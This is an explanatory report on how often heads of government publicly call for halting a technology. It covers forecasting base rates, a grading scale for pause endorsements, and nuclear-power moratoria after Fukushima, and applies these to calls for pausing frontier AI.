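# How often heads of government publicly endorse pausing a technology: base rates and historical cases

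## What a base rate is and why leaders' calls for a pause are counted

Heads of government, meaning the prime ministers, chancellors and executive presidents who run countries, mostly promote new technology or leave it to others. Occasionally one calls for a technology to be stopped, at least temporarily, as leaders have done with nuclear reactors, weapons tests and human cloning. Campaigners would like them to do the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. How likely is a sitting head of government to publicly call for a pause on AI, and how much do the older cases help answer that question?

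A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases, which together are called the reference class. Here, it is how often leaders have called for a halt when an earlier technology frightened people. Starting with that frequency, and only then looking at what is special about the current case, is what forecasters call the outside view. A forecaster can instead start with the details of the case, such as which leaders are worried, what their scientists have told them, and who faces an election. For example, on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a tipping point, which would be useful to know when predicting the British government's next move.

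### Where the idea comes from

The psychological research on this dates from the early 1970s, when Kahneman and Tversky reported a series of studies in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* in which people predicted by resemblance. They ranked outcomes by how well each one fitted their impression of the case, and paid little or no attention to how common the outcomes were. Both sophisticated and naive subjects did this. The best-known study used a personality sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., and a list of nine fields he might be studying. One group estimated the share of students in each field, another judged how much Tom W. resembled the students in each field, and a third judged how likely he was to be studying each one. The ranking by likelihood followed the ranking by resemblance, so people could rate a small field as more likely than a large one if its students seemed more like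 Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a remedy a few years later in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They separated two kinds of information. Case data describe the particular thing being predicted, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Base-rate data describe how similar things have turned out, such as the sales of other novels. People rely on case data even when they have little of it, and Kahneman and Tversky thought this neglect of base rates was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. Their standard example was planning. A builder who thinks through the job will find each possible delay unlikely, whether a strike, a late delivery or freak weather, and will miss that at least one of them may well occur. Somebody who asks only how long such buildings usually take doesn't need to guess which thing will go wrong. Kahneman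 and Tversky called these the "internal" and "external" approaches, and the external approach later became known as the outside view.

The base rate is a starting point, and the forecaster then moves away from it by an amount that depends on how good the case data are. Take some invented figures. Twenty technologies have each gone through a public scare, and in two of the twenty a sitting head of government called for a halt, so the base rate is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. A forecaster reads a month of alarming news about a twenty-first technology and feels that the chance this time is 60 per cent. If feelings of that sort had matched past outcomes perfectly, 60 would be the right answer. If they had been worthless, the right answer would be 10, whatever the news. Suppose they deserve a fifth of the weight:

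10 + 0.2 × (60 − 10) = 20 per cent.

The news has doubled the estimate, which is a large increase but far less than a sixfold one. Kahneman and Tversky's rule was that the less predictable an outcome is, the closer the forecast should be to the average for its class. What politicians will say next year is not very predictable, so the forecast should stay fairly close to that average.

They were modest about all this. Nobody had tested their procedure systematically, and they promised only some protection against completely unrealistic predictions.

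### Is AI too unusual for this?

One objection is that AI has no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia, are essentially unique. On such questions, an expert has only data about the case itself.

The complaint has some force against forecasts of what AI will do, but less against a forecast of what prime ministers will say, because a politician asking for a halt to something dangerous is a familiar event even when the dangerous thing is new. Kahneman and Tversky recommended changing the question in this way. They pointed out that the costs of developing two very different products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the two projects overran their budgets may be quite comparable. They also warned that people who know a case in detail, or are deeply involved in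 it, tend to overestimate how unusual it is, a warning that applies to most people who work on AI policy.

The next step is to choose the reference class, and no single choice is clearly right. For a book, the class could be books by the same author, books on the same topic or books of the same general type. A wide class gives more data but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one resembles the case better but may contain almost no examples. The same trade-off applies to leaders and technologies. Every new technology since 1945 would make a huge class, but nearly all of it would be irrelevant, since leaders faced no pressure to halt technologies such as the dishwasher. Technologies that prominent scientists called catastrophic are a much better match for AI, but there are few of them. The unit matters as much as the class. In the example above, 2 in 20 was a rate per technology. The rate per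 leader per year in office would be tiny, because for each technology there are many leaders who could have called for a pause and many years in which they could have done so. The probability that Burnham will call for a pause may therefore be very different from the probability that any of the world's nearly two hundred heads of government will.

### Whose call counts

The head of government leads a country's executive, while the head of state formally represents the country and in many countries does not govern. In the United States, the president holds both offices. In Germany, the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, runs the government, and the federal president is head of state with a largely ceremonial role. Finland also splits the offices, but its president, Alexander Stubb, shares responsibility for foreign policy, while the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, leads the government.

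This report counts the French president as a head of government. The constitution makes the president head of state and gives the direction of the government to a prime minister, but in ordinary times the president chairs the cabinet and sets its course. The classification is doubtful during "cohabitation", when the president's opponents hold the majority in parliament and the prime minister runs domestic policy.

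In September 2026 a group of leaders signed a joint appeal on AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, Aguirre (2026) put the number of countries behind it at 22. The Finnish president's site lists 22 names, but they represent 20 countries, because Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo both signed for Finland and Ursula von der Leyen heads the European Commission. Apart from von der Leyen, the signatories are three foreign ministers, twelve prime ministers or chancellors, and six presidents. Of the presidents, William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa run their governments, while Stubb, Edgars Rinkēvičs of Latvia and Maia Sandu of Moldova have prime ministers who do that. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan also has a prime minister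 but dominates the executive. The count is therefore 22 for signatories, 20 for countries, and 14 or 15 for national leaders who run their governments, depending on whether Tokayev is included.

The narrow figure matters because a head of government can usually act on a call for a pause, or at least has to explain why no action followed. A ceremonial president who asks for a halt may be expressing the government's private view, or may be speaking because the government will not.

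### Pause, ban, slowdown, regulation

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to developing, testing or using a technology. Its proponents intend the halt to be temporary or to last until some condition is met. A ban is a halt with no intended end. A slowdown lets the work continue at a lower speed. Ordinary regulation sets requirements, such as tests, licences or reports, and lets anyone who meets them work at any speed.

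All four had supporters in 2026. In August, Bolt (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a total pause in AI development. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued for banning only superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in September for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The leaders on the Finnish list asked for regulation: mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps an international institution to set standards. Sanders, Miotti and Amodei, none of whom is a head of government, went further than the leaders did.

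Headlines often blur these distinctions. In June 2026 the Ugandan newspaper New Vision ran an agency story titled *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The company had in fact favoured having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" such work, so that society and safety research could catch up. Wanting the option to pause falls short of wanting a pause, and the company's phrase also covers merely slowing down. If a prime minister had used those words, a careless compiler would have recorded them as a call for a halt.

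Some real requests also fall between these definitions. Aguirre wanted to halt only the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He gave no end date or condition for restarting, so his request is closer to a partial ban than to a pause as defined above, though many people would call it a pause. A pause "until it is safe" does have a condition for restarting, but it will never end if nobody can ever show that the technology is safe.

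### Why count the call and not the policy

A leader's public call for a pause makes a better forecasting question than a policy does, mainly because people who disagree about everything else can usually agree on whether the call happened. It has a speaker, a date and a wording. Burnham's statement, for example, was clearly a grave warning and not a call for a pause. The Prime Minister's Office published a summary with quotations, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), on the afternoon he spoke. He asked for international agreement on four "guardrails": human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. The summary contains no request for a pause. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report of the same hearing published by ABC News, also describes him warning of significant harm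 and proposing human control, not a halt.

Refusals can be just as easy to date. When asked in September about the executives' wish to slow down, President Donald Trump complained of "negative forces" worried about "things that won't happen", Hürriyet Daily News reported. Such a refusal is better evidence than silence, because a silent leader may simply not have been asked.

Policies are harder to date. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, the participants committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The commitment has a date, but the framework could be counted as beginning when officials agree a text, when the first developer submits a model, or when somebody first enforces a rule.

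Leaders' calls for a pause also don't always match policy. The leader of a country with no frontier AI company can ask the United States and China to stop, but has nothing to halt at home. A prime minister with a weak coalition may call for a moratorium that parliament then refuses. Conversely, a regulator can hold back permits for years while the head of government says nothing, or a leader can endorse a halt that a court or legislature has already imposed. A count of only laws and decrees would miss the first two kinds of case and would probably misdate the endorsement in the last.

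Calling for a pause is easier than imposing one, so calls should be more frequent than halts and come earlier where both occur. A forecast that some leader will call for an AI pause therefore doesn't imply that anyone will stop training models.

### Rare, bunched and badly remembered

The outside view is hard to apply here because calls for a halt are so rare that a single disputed case can change the rate a good deal. In the invented example, one more call would have raised it from 10 to 15 per cent.

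Leaders' calls for a pause are also better recorded than their absence. Newspapers and later history books report it when a president demands a halt, but not when one lets a frightening technology go ahead without comment. Suppose a researcher working from memory collects ten technologies over which leaders called for a halt and can think of only two over which none did. The researcher's rate would be 10 in 12, or 83 per cent. If there were actually ninety technologies with no call, the true rate would be 10 in 100. The error comes entirely from the cases without a call that the researcher never looked for.

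Calls for a pause also cluster. One accident can make a dozen governments consider the same reactor design or laboratory technique in the same week, and leaders listen to each other and to the same frightened voters. If seven of ten calls followed one accident and the other three arose separately, the ten calls came from only four separate occasions. A forecaster who treats them as ten independent events will be far too confident about the next call.

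## Deciding which statements count as endorsing a pause

Calls for a halt are so rare that including or excluding a single leader can greatly change the rate. The rules therefore have to be set before the researcher sees the cases, or they could be chosen to produce a particular rate. The rules below grade each statement from 0 to 4. Because they treat all leaders alike, they will sometimes seem unfair to a particular leader.

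### What to record about a statement

The person classifying a statement first identifies the speaker and the office the speaker held when the statement was made. Headlines are little help with this. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* lists Mary Robinson among the signatories, but Robinson left the Irish presidency in 1997, and an Irish president doesn't run the government. Former presidents and prime ministers also signed The Elders' March 2026 appeal, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. Retired leaders won't have to carry out what they propose, so they can speak more freely, and counting them would inflate the rate. Opposition politicians have the same freedom, so their statements count only if they repeat them in office.

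The coder next examines the exact words, in the original language where possible. Manifold's *Which famous people will name AI as an existential threat before 2026?*, a play-money prediction market, counted Ursula von der Leyen as a Yes, although a commenter conceded that she had only discussed the threat as a possibility. A coder who works from the exact words can at least show others the basis for the decision.

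The coder then records whether the leader wants to pause research, testing, deployment or construction. A halt to building reactors leaves existing ones running, and a halt to using AI in schools still lets companies train new models. Keyword searches can return false matches. For example, the "AI moratorium" that the US Congress debated in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI, rather than pausing AI itself.

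The last entries are the restriction's territory, duration and condition for ending. Speakers often leave these out, and the coder should then write "not stated" instead of guessing. If the speaker gives no end date, the coder records a ban if the words imply permanence, such as "never" or "outlaw", and a pause otherwise.

### The endorsement scale

| Grade | What the leader does | Invented example |
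|---|---|---|
| 0 | Says nothing, or rejects a halt | "Our scientists lead the world in this, and I won't tell them to stop." |
| 1 | Warns, or calls for regulation | "These systems could do great harm, so companies should have to test them before release." |
| 2 | Calls for a slower pace | "The companies are going too fast, and I want them to slow down." |
| 3 | Explicitly calls for a halt | "Every country should stop training more powerful models until we know how to control them." |
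| 4 | Orders a halt at home | "From midnight, nobody in this country may train a model above the limit in today's decree." |

A statement gets the highest grade that any sentence in it reaches. Silence and refusal both get grade 0, but the coder should note which it was. The grades measure how far a leader went and are a poor guide to the practical effect. For example, a decree gets a 4 even if it stops nothing because the country has no AI companies.

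The line between grades 2 and 3 matters most, and a speaker can blur it with a word like "pacing". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the term to announce that the company had stopped some of its training. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, citing The Verge, describes the word as deliberately fuzzy and as industry shorthand for a targeted slowdown. A prime minister who asks companies to "pace themselves" gets a 2, while one who says which work should stop gets a 3, even if other work continues. The entry for the object shows how narrow the halt is.

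The strict count covers grade 3 and 4 statements by sitting heads of government. The broad count adds their grade 2 statements, as well as grade 2 to 4 statements by ministers and by heads of state who don't run the government. Suppose that during one scare a prime minister asks for a slower pace, another country's energy minister suspends permits, and a ceremonial president and a chancellor each ask for a halt. The strict count is 1, for the chancellor, and the broad count is 4. A leader who makes the same call in ten speeches during one scare counts as one case.

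### Hard choices

A leader who signs a joint communiqué has publicly endorsed its words. The coder should count every head of government who signed by name or adopted the text in person at a summit, and give each of them the text's grade. The coder should record the signatures as one occasion, however, because officials usually draft such texts and one negotiation can produce twenty endorsements. Signatories of the September 2026 appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland receive only a 1, because the appeal calls for testing and standards.

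Sometimes a cabinet or ministry stops a technology and the head of government says nothing. These decisions go in the broad count, because prime ministers answer for what their cabinets decide. They stay out of the strict count because silence may not mean agreement, since a prime minister in a coalition may have lost the argument. A decision moves to the strict count if the leader signs the order, announces it or defends it in public, as Angela Merkel did when Germany shut its oldest reactors in 2011.

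The grade for a decision to stop funding depends on who pays for the work. If the state pays for nearly all of it, ending the grants stops the work, and the leader gets a 4. If companies can carry on with their own money, ending the grants only slows the work, and the leader gets a 2 when the stated reason is danger and a 0 when it is the budget. Bill Clinton's 1997 decision on human cloning gets a 3 because he also asked privately funded scientists to hold off.

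Permanent bans are hard to classify. Anyone who wants a technology banned for good presumably also wants it stopped now, but a ban can be an easy gesture against something hardly anybody plans to do, whereas a pause usually interrupts work already under way. Question writers often merge the two. For example, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* defines a moratorium as a "halt or prohibition" with serious enforcement. This report gives a ban the same grade as a pause and marks it as a ban in a separate column, so readers can calculate the strict count with or without bans.

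Conditional support is common among rivals. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. The same statement from a head of government would score a 2 at most. A condition like this may be an honest description of the problem or a polite refusal. Coders can't tell which the speaker intends, but they can check whether the speaker asks for anything. "We should all stop, and we will stop when the others do" is a request for a halt and gets a 3. "If everyone else stopped, we would consider it" requests nothing and gets a 1. Other researchers may reasonably draw this line elsewhere, so coders should mark every conditional call to let them recount.

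A statement counts as endorsing a pause only if it would require the speaker's own country to stop if it were doing the same work. A call for only rivals to stop therefore gets a 0, as when a president wants foreign laboratories closed while domestic ones expand. The fear behind such a call may be real, but the call is usually an opinion about who should have the technology. A prime minister whose country has no AI industry can still meet the criterion by asking everyone to stop, since the request would bind that country too.

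### How the wording decides a forecast

Forecasting websites face the same problem, because someone has to declare each question settled. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024), which opened in March 2024, required a pause on runs over a certain size, a safety motive and an announcement by the deadline of 1 January 2026. The community estimate, from 85 forecasters, was 2.5 per cent. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* is a copy of the question that includes its conditions. An announcement by one company was enough, and even a one-day pause would have counted.

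OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August 2026, more than seven months after the question's deadline. Even a year earlier, the pause might not have counted. It involved one company, was made for safety reasons and lasted long enough, but the question also required a pause on all runs above a certain size. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on its latest models intended for deployment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, but that smaller ones continued, as did other research and product work. One could argue for Yes because the biggest run had stopped, and so everything above some size had stopped, or for No because OpenAI chose what to stop by model and type of training and never named a size. The argument for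 No seems slightly better, so a forecaster who predicted the pause could still have got the question wrong.

The same announcement would have fitted an earlier Metaculus question much more easily. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (Jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether each of three companies would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three. In August 2026, however, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and many Astra workloads were still paused.

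Looser wording should also raise the probability. In Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, a "meaningful limitation" counts as well as a pause, and in May 2026 the market stood at 25 per cent, ten times the Metaculus figure. Wording can't explain the whole gap, because the Manifold deadline was a year later and the market had hardly any traders. Manifold's copy of the laboratory question was once at 12 per cent with the same criteria as the original, so the two sites' users also forecast differently.

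In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on AI policy with about 20 participants, of whom five or six typically forecast each question. They defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster, or a series of them within 30 days, that triggers a public statement of concern from a head of state, cabinet member or similar official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Such a statement scores only 1 on the endorsement scale. The definition is easy to check, but it depends on how readily politicians speak out as well as on how bad the disaster is. A statement from one British cabinet minister would meet it, but a joint statement from all 22 signatories of the September 2026 appeal would not, because none of them represents China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

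Metaculus now advises question writers not to let an answer depend on somebody saying particular words, unless these are formal or well-defined terms. One of its examples of a poor question asks when the losing candidate would concede the 2020 US presidential election. People under great pressure to say something tend to choose vague or softened words, and forecasters then argue about what those words meant. This is a serious objection to forecasting leaders' calls for a pause, and it weakens the claim that calls are easier to date than policies. The scale reduces the problem because it is based on whether a leader asks for a stop, whatever the wording, but some statements will still be borderline. Grade 4 is the least affected because it involves a decree, which is an action.

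### Checking that two coders agree

Two coders should grade the same statements independently to show how much the rules leave to judgement. They should also not know what happened next, because a coder who knows that a leader later shut the reactors will read more into the earlier speech. In an invented example, the coders sort 100 statements by whether each reaches grade 3.

| | Coder B: halt | Coder B: no halt | Total |
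|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: halt | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Coder A: no halt | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The coders agree on 94 statements, but most of those are easy cases in which nobody called for anything. Even if both had answered at random in these proportions, they would have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, give the formula as

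κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>c</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>c</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>c</sub> is the share expected by chance. By chance, both coders would say "halt" in 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008 of cases and "no halt" in 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828, so p<sub>c</sub> is 0.836 and

κ = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.63.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.63 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "good" on Altman's, both listed by Silveira and Siqueira.

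Kappa can fall sharply when one answer is rare. Suppose the coders again agree on 94 statements, but only one of those is a halt, and each coder also finds three halts that the other rejects. Kappa then drops to 0.22. Silveira and Siqueira compared agreement measures on more than a million possible tables. They consider kappa problematic for this sort of reason and prefer two alternatives, G and AC1. G is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, which is 0.88 in both examples.

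The fall in kappa is a useful warning for anyone counting calls for a pause. In the second example, both coders would report the same rate, 4 in 100, but only one of the seven statements that either coder counted was counted by both. In the first example, six of twelve were. G does not reflect this difference, so a researcher should publish all four cells of the table along with any coefficient.

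Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, can also be used for the full scale from 0 to 4. *Assessing human–nature connection*, a study of wetlands, used it for ranked items. It is less suitable here because the strict count depends entirely on the line between 2 and 3, and weighted kappa treats a disagreement there as minor.

### A question that somebody can resolve

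Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes only if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will leaders turn against AI?" fails this test. A good question also specifies what evidence will be used to decide the answer. For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, which concerns very large training runs, relies on developers' statements and on estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

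No definition of endorsing a pause will cover every statement, so someone must have the power to decide unclear cases. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. As the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a "resolution council" for such judgements, and *Systematizing epistemics* recommends that the intent of the question guide them.

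The model text below applies the strict count to AI and includes bans. Its most debatable clause excludes calls to prohibit only superintelligence, and dropping it would make a Yes more likely.

The question "Will a sitting head of government call for a halt to frontier AI training in 2027?" resolves Yes if, between 00:00 UTC on 1 January and 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, the sitting head of government of at least one UN member state publicly calls for a halt to training the most capable general-purpose AI models, or orders such a halt at home. Otherwise it resolves No. An attached list names the office that counts in each country. Former leaders, ministers, ceremonial heads of state and the president of the European Commission do not count. The leader must ask for the training to stop, in any words. The halt may be permanent or last for any length of time, and may cover only models above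 a stated size or capability, provided that it would stop training that developers are doing or have announced. A request for all countries to stop together counts, even if the leader's own country would wait for the others. A joint statement counts if the leader signed it by name or adopted it in person at a summit. Warnings, calls for regulation or a slower pace, offers to consider a halt, and demands that only rivals stop do not count, nor do calls to prohibit only systems that nobody can yet build, such as superintelligence. The evidence must be an official transcript, recording, signed text or decree or, if none is available, direct quotations in reports by two international news agencies. The original language takes precedence over translations. If the answer is unclear, three people with no stake in it decide by majority by 31 January 2028. They should follow the purpose of the question,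 which is to establish whether someone who runs a government asked for this training to stop.

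## Nuclear power: leaders who halted it and leaders who did not

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan. Three reactors melted down, and over several days television viewers around the world watched explosions blow the tops off reactor buildings. Leaders' responses in the following weeks are probably the best evidence available on how often leaders call for a halt, because every government with a reactor faced the same question in the same week, and a UN body had already counted those governments. For most technologies, nobody knows how many leaders could have called for a halt but didn't.

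### Who could have called for a halt

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *International Status and Prospects of Nuclear Power* (2010) counted 29 countries operating 441 reactors in August 2010. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2011) lists the same 29 for the end of that year. The reactor total includes six in Taiwan, which the agency doesn't list as a country, so counting Taiwan's government separately raises the denominator to 30. Iran didn't commission its first plant until September 2011, so it was still a country planning nuclear power when the Fukushima accident happened.

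Countries planning a first nuclear plant are harder to count. The agency's 2010 report mentions 65 countries with some interest in one, but 31 of them had no plans and only wanted to learn about the issues. Of the other 34, fourteen were considering a programme and leaning towards it, seven were preparing without a final decision, ten had decided to go ahead, two had ordered a plant and one was building. The better denominator is 34, because the other 31 countries had no plan for a leader to halt. The agency's table gives the number of countries at each stage without naming them, so deciding whether a particular country is among the 34 takes some guesswork.

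The count also has a closing date of 30 June 2011, which gives leaders more than three months to react but excludes decisions that took longer to negotiate domestically. The main case excluded is Belgium, where politicians did not reconfirm an older plan to close the country's reactors until October.

### Merkel's three months

Germany had 17 reactors. Around the turn of the century, a government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to phase them out, but Angela Merkel's coalition extended their lives in autumn 2010. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension. "This is a moratorium and this moratorium is valid for three months," she said, in Reuters's (2011) translation. DW's *Extension on ice* (2011) reported that the oldest reactors would have to close almost immediately, at least temporarily. On 15 March, after meeting the premiers of the states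 with nuclear plants, Merkel announced that seven reactors would stop during a safety review and that the moratorium would last until 15 June, according to IndustryWeek's *Germany Shuts Down Seven Reactors Temporarily*.

Merkel's announcement on 14 March is harder to grade than the one on 15 March. In SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Kein Moratorium ohne Gesetz* (2011), Brigitte Zypries, a former justice minister speaking for the opposition, objected that parliament had passed the extension as a law and that a chancellor can't suspend a law by declaration. If Zypries was right, Merkel's first announcement only called for a halt, which is a 3. The shutdown on 15 March was an order, which is a 4. German courts later held the order unlawful for the Biblis plant, but the reactors did stop, so the grade stands.

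Merkel also defined "moratorium" herself, which makes hers one of the easiest statements in these cases to code. In a 16 April interview on the German federal government's website (Bundesregierung, 2011), she said that a moratorium basically means taking a pause, that this one applied to the extension of reactor lives, and that the government had ordered the seven older plants off the grid while it lasted.

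The seven reactors never restarted, although many observers at the time expected the pause to be cosmetic. The Warsaw think tank OSW, in *Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), described the measures as mainly a public relations trick to calm voters before elections, which may have been a fair reading of the motive. On 9 June Merkel told parliament that Fukushima had changed her attitude to nuclear energy, although she had fought for the extension the previous autumn. The Bundesregierung published the speech as *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (2011). The same month her government approved laws to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The seven reactors and one more shut permanently in August, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Technology Review 2012* (2012). The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that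 followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The three-month pause turned into a ban. Under the coding rules this is still one case, because the same leader made both decisions in the same episode. The outcome weakens the assumption that a pause is a milder commitment than a ban.

### Wen Jiabao's nineteen months

At the end of 2010, China was building 28 of the 67 reactors under construction worldwide, more than any other country. On 16 March 2011, Premier Wen Jiabao presided over a meeting of its cabinet, the State Council (Xinhua, *China freezes nuke plants approvals*, 2011). The cabinet announced, "We will temporarily suspend approval of nuclear power projects" (translation from The Independent, *Beijing halts atomic energy programme*), and the suspension included projects at an early stage. The cabinet also ordered safety checks at existing plants and an immediate halt to work at building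 sites that failed to meet the standards (Liu, 2011, *Approvals halted for new nuclear plants*).

Wen chaired the meeting that adopted the statement, so he gets its grade, a 4. The suspension covered only future projects, meaning new applications and as many as 25 planned reactors that already had approval. The same statement declared all of China's operating reactors safe. *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017), a country-by-country review from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, reports that inspectors finished their checks by June without closing any of those reactors, and that building continued at existing sites with some delays.

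China's formal pause lasted about nineteen months. *China's emerging nuclear power policy*, from World Nuclear News, reported that in October 2012 Wen presented a "steady" return to building, with a small number of approvals each year and only for the newest type of design. The capacity target for 2020 fell from 80 gigawatts to 58. According to the NEA, approvals for new construction projects didn't resume until early 2015, so the slowdown continued after the formal pause ended. Even so, Chinese nuclear capacity doubled between 2012 and 2015.

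Merkel and Wen acted within two days of each other and both get a 4, although Merkel ended Germany's nuclear industry and Wen only delayed China's.

### Japan and Switzerland

The German and Chinese grades are based on official texts. The grades that follow for other leaders are based on the general historical record, so a coder with full transcripts might change some of them by a point.

On 6 May 2011 Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked the utility Chubu Electric to stop every reactor at its Hamaoka plant until the plant had better protection against tsunamis. Hamaoka is on a coast where seismologists expected a very large earthquake. Kan had no legal power to compel the company, but it agreed within days. The request scores a 3, though it covered only one plant, and Kan did not order a national shutdown. In July he said that Japan should aim to do without nuclear power eventually,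 which doesn't count as a halt because the aim was distant.

Japan's other reactors also shut down, although no prime minister had ordered it. They went offline one at a time for routine maintenance and didn't restart, and by the end of November less than a fifth of the country's nuclear capacity was running. A count of leaders' calls includes the request about one plant but misses the wider shutdown, which eventually took nearly all 54 reactors offline.

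In Switzerland the energy minister, Doris Leuthard, suspended the applications for new reactors on 14 March, the same day as Merkel's announcement. Leuthard was a minister, so the decision goes in the broad count. Switzerland has no prime minister. Seven federal councillors govern jointly, and in May they decided to give up on new reactors and let the existing ones close at the end of their lives. If the council is the head of government, Switzerland belongs in the strict count as well. The calculation below leaves it out because no single leader made the decision, but this is only a convention.

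### Leaders with only a plan to stop

Italy had closed its last reactor in 1990, and Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build new ones. In March 2011 it imposed a one-year moratorium on its own programme. In April, appearing with the French president, Berlusconi said that nuclear power was still the future and that the moratorium was meant to prevent an approaching referendum from blocking it for much longer than a year. The referendum went ahead in June, and Italians voted overwhelmingly against the programme.

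This case scores 4 on the scale because the government ordered a halt and the prime minister publicly defended it, even though his defence implied that he didn't sincerely support it. The scale doesn't grade sincerity, since that would let coders give almost any politician whatever score they liked. The motive still matters for forecasting, because this halt, one of the clearest in the data, was an attempt to save the technology.

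Hugo Chávez of Venezuela announced in mid-March that he had frozen the country's early plans for a reactor, which Russia was to supply. This is another 4, though the freeze gave up little because construction hadn't begun. Benjamin Netanyahu told an American television interviewer on 17 March that the accident had made him reconsider nuclear power and that he didn't expect Israel to pursue it in the coming years. His statement is scored here as a doubtful 3, because it would score lower if it was only a prediction and not a decision.

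Thailand's government under Abhisit Vejjajiva delayed the country's first reactor by three years, and in 2012 his successor's government delayed it by three more, officially to ensure safety and improve public understanding. Postponing a reactor that remains planned counts as slowing down, so Abhisit gets a 2 and enters only the broad count. According to the NEA, Thailand still planned two reactors for 2036.

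Of the countries that had strongly signalled their intention to build nuclear plants, a few cancelled or revised their plans and others waited, "but most continued their programs", according to the IAEA's annual report, as quoted by GPS Daily. UPI (2012) reported that Turkey and the United Arab Emirates continued working with their suppliers, and that Belarus, Bangladesh and Vietnam signed agreements with Russia before the end of 2011. The IAEA's later figures are consistent with this. Its annual report for 2012 counted 29 countries at the serious stages of planning at the end of 2011, down from 34 in August 2010. Iran must be one of the five missing countries, since it left the list when it opened its plant.

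### The leaders who refused

Several leaders faced the same pressure but did not halt nuclear power. Barack Obama asked the American regulator on 17 March 2011 for a full review of the country's plants, and kept nuclear power in his energy plans. Manmohan Singh told India's parliament on 14 March that he had ordered safety checks. Construction began on only four reactors worldwide in 2011, compared with 16 the year before, and two of the four were in India. David Cameron's government commissioned a safety report from its chief inspector and kept its programme of new reactors.

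Nicolas Sarkozy ruled out giving up nuclear power, and at the end of March he travelled to Tokyo to call for international safety standards. France got 74 per cent of its electricity from reactors in 2010, so a halt was hardly feasible. Dmitry Medvedev's Russia sold reactors as well as running them, and within days of the accident he was discussing a Turkish plant with Turkey's prime minister. South Korea also sold reactors, and on 14 March its president, Lee Myung-bak, was in the United Arab Emirates for the ceremony to begin work on four of them. At home, his government ordered inspections, which found no problems. It also committed about a billion dollars to safety upgrades and said its expansion plan would not change.

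All six get a 1 because each asked for checks or tougher rules. Each entry should also note that the leader refused a halt. A safety review seems to have been the standard response of governments that wanted to keep their reactors, and it gave leaders a respectable answer to people who wanted stronger action.

### Why Germany stopped and France did not

Physical danger explains very little of why some leaders halted nuclear power and others did not. *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider, 2025) cites a comparison by Rinscheid and colleagues of rich countries' nuclear energy use per person and exposure to natural disasters. Germany scored low on both, yet its reaction was the most extreme.

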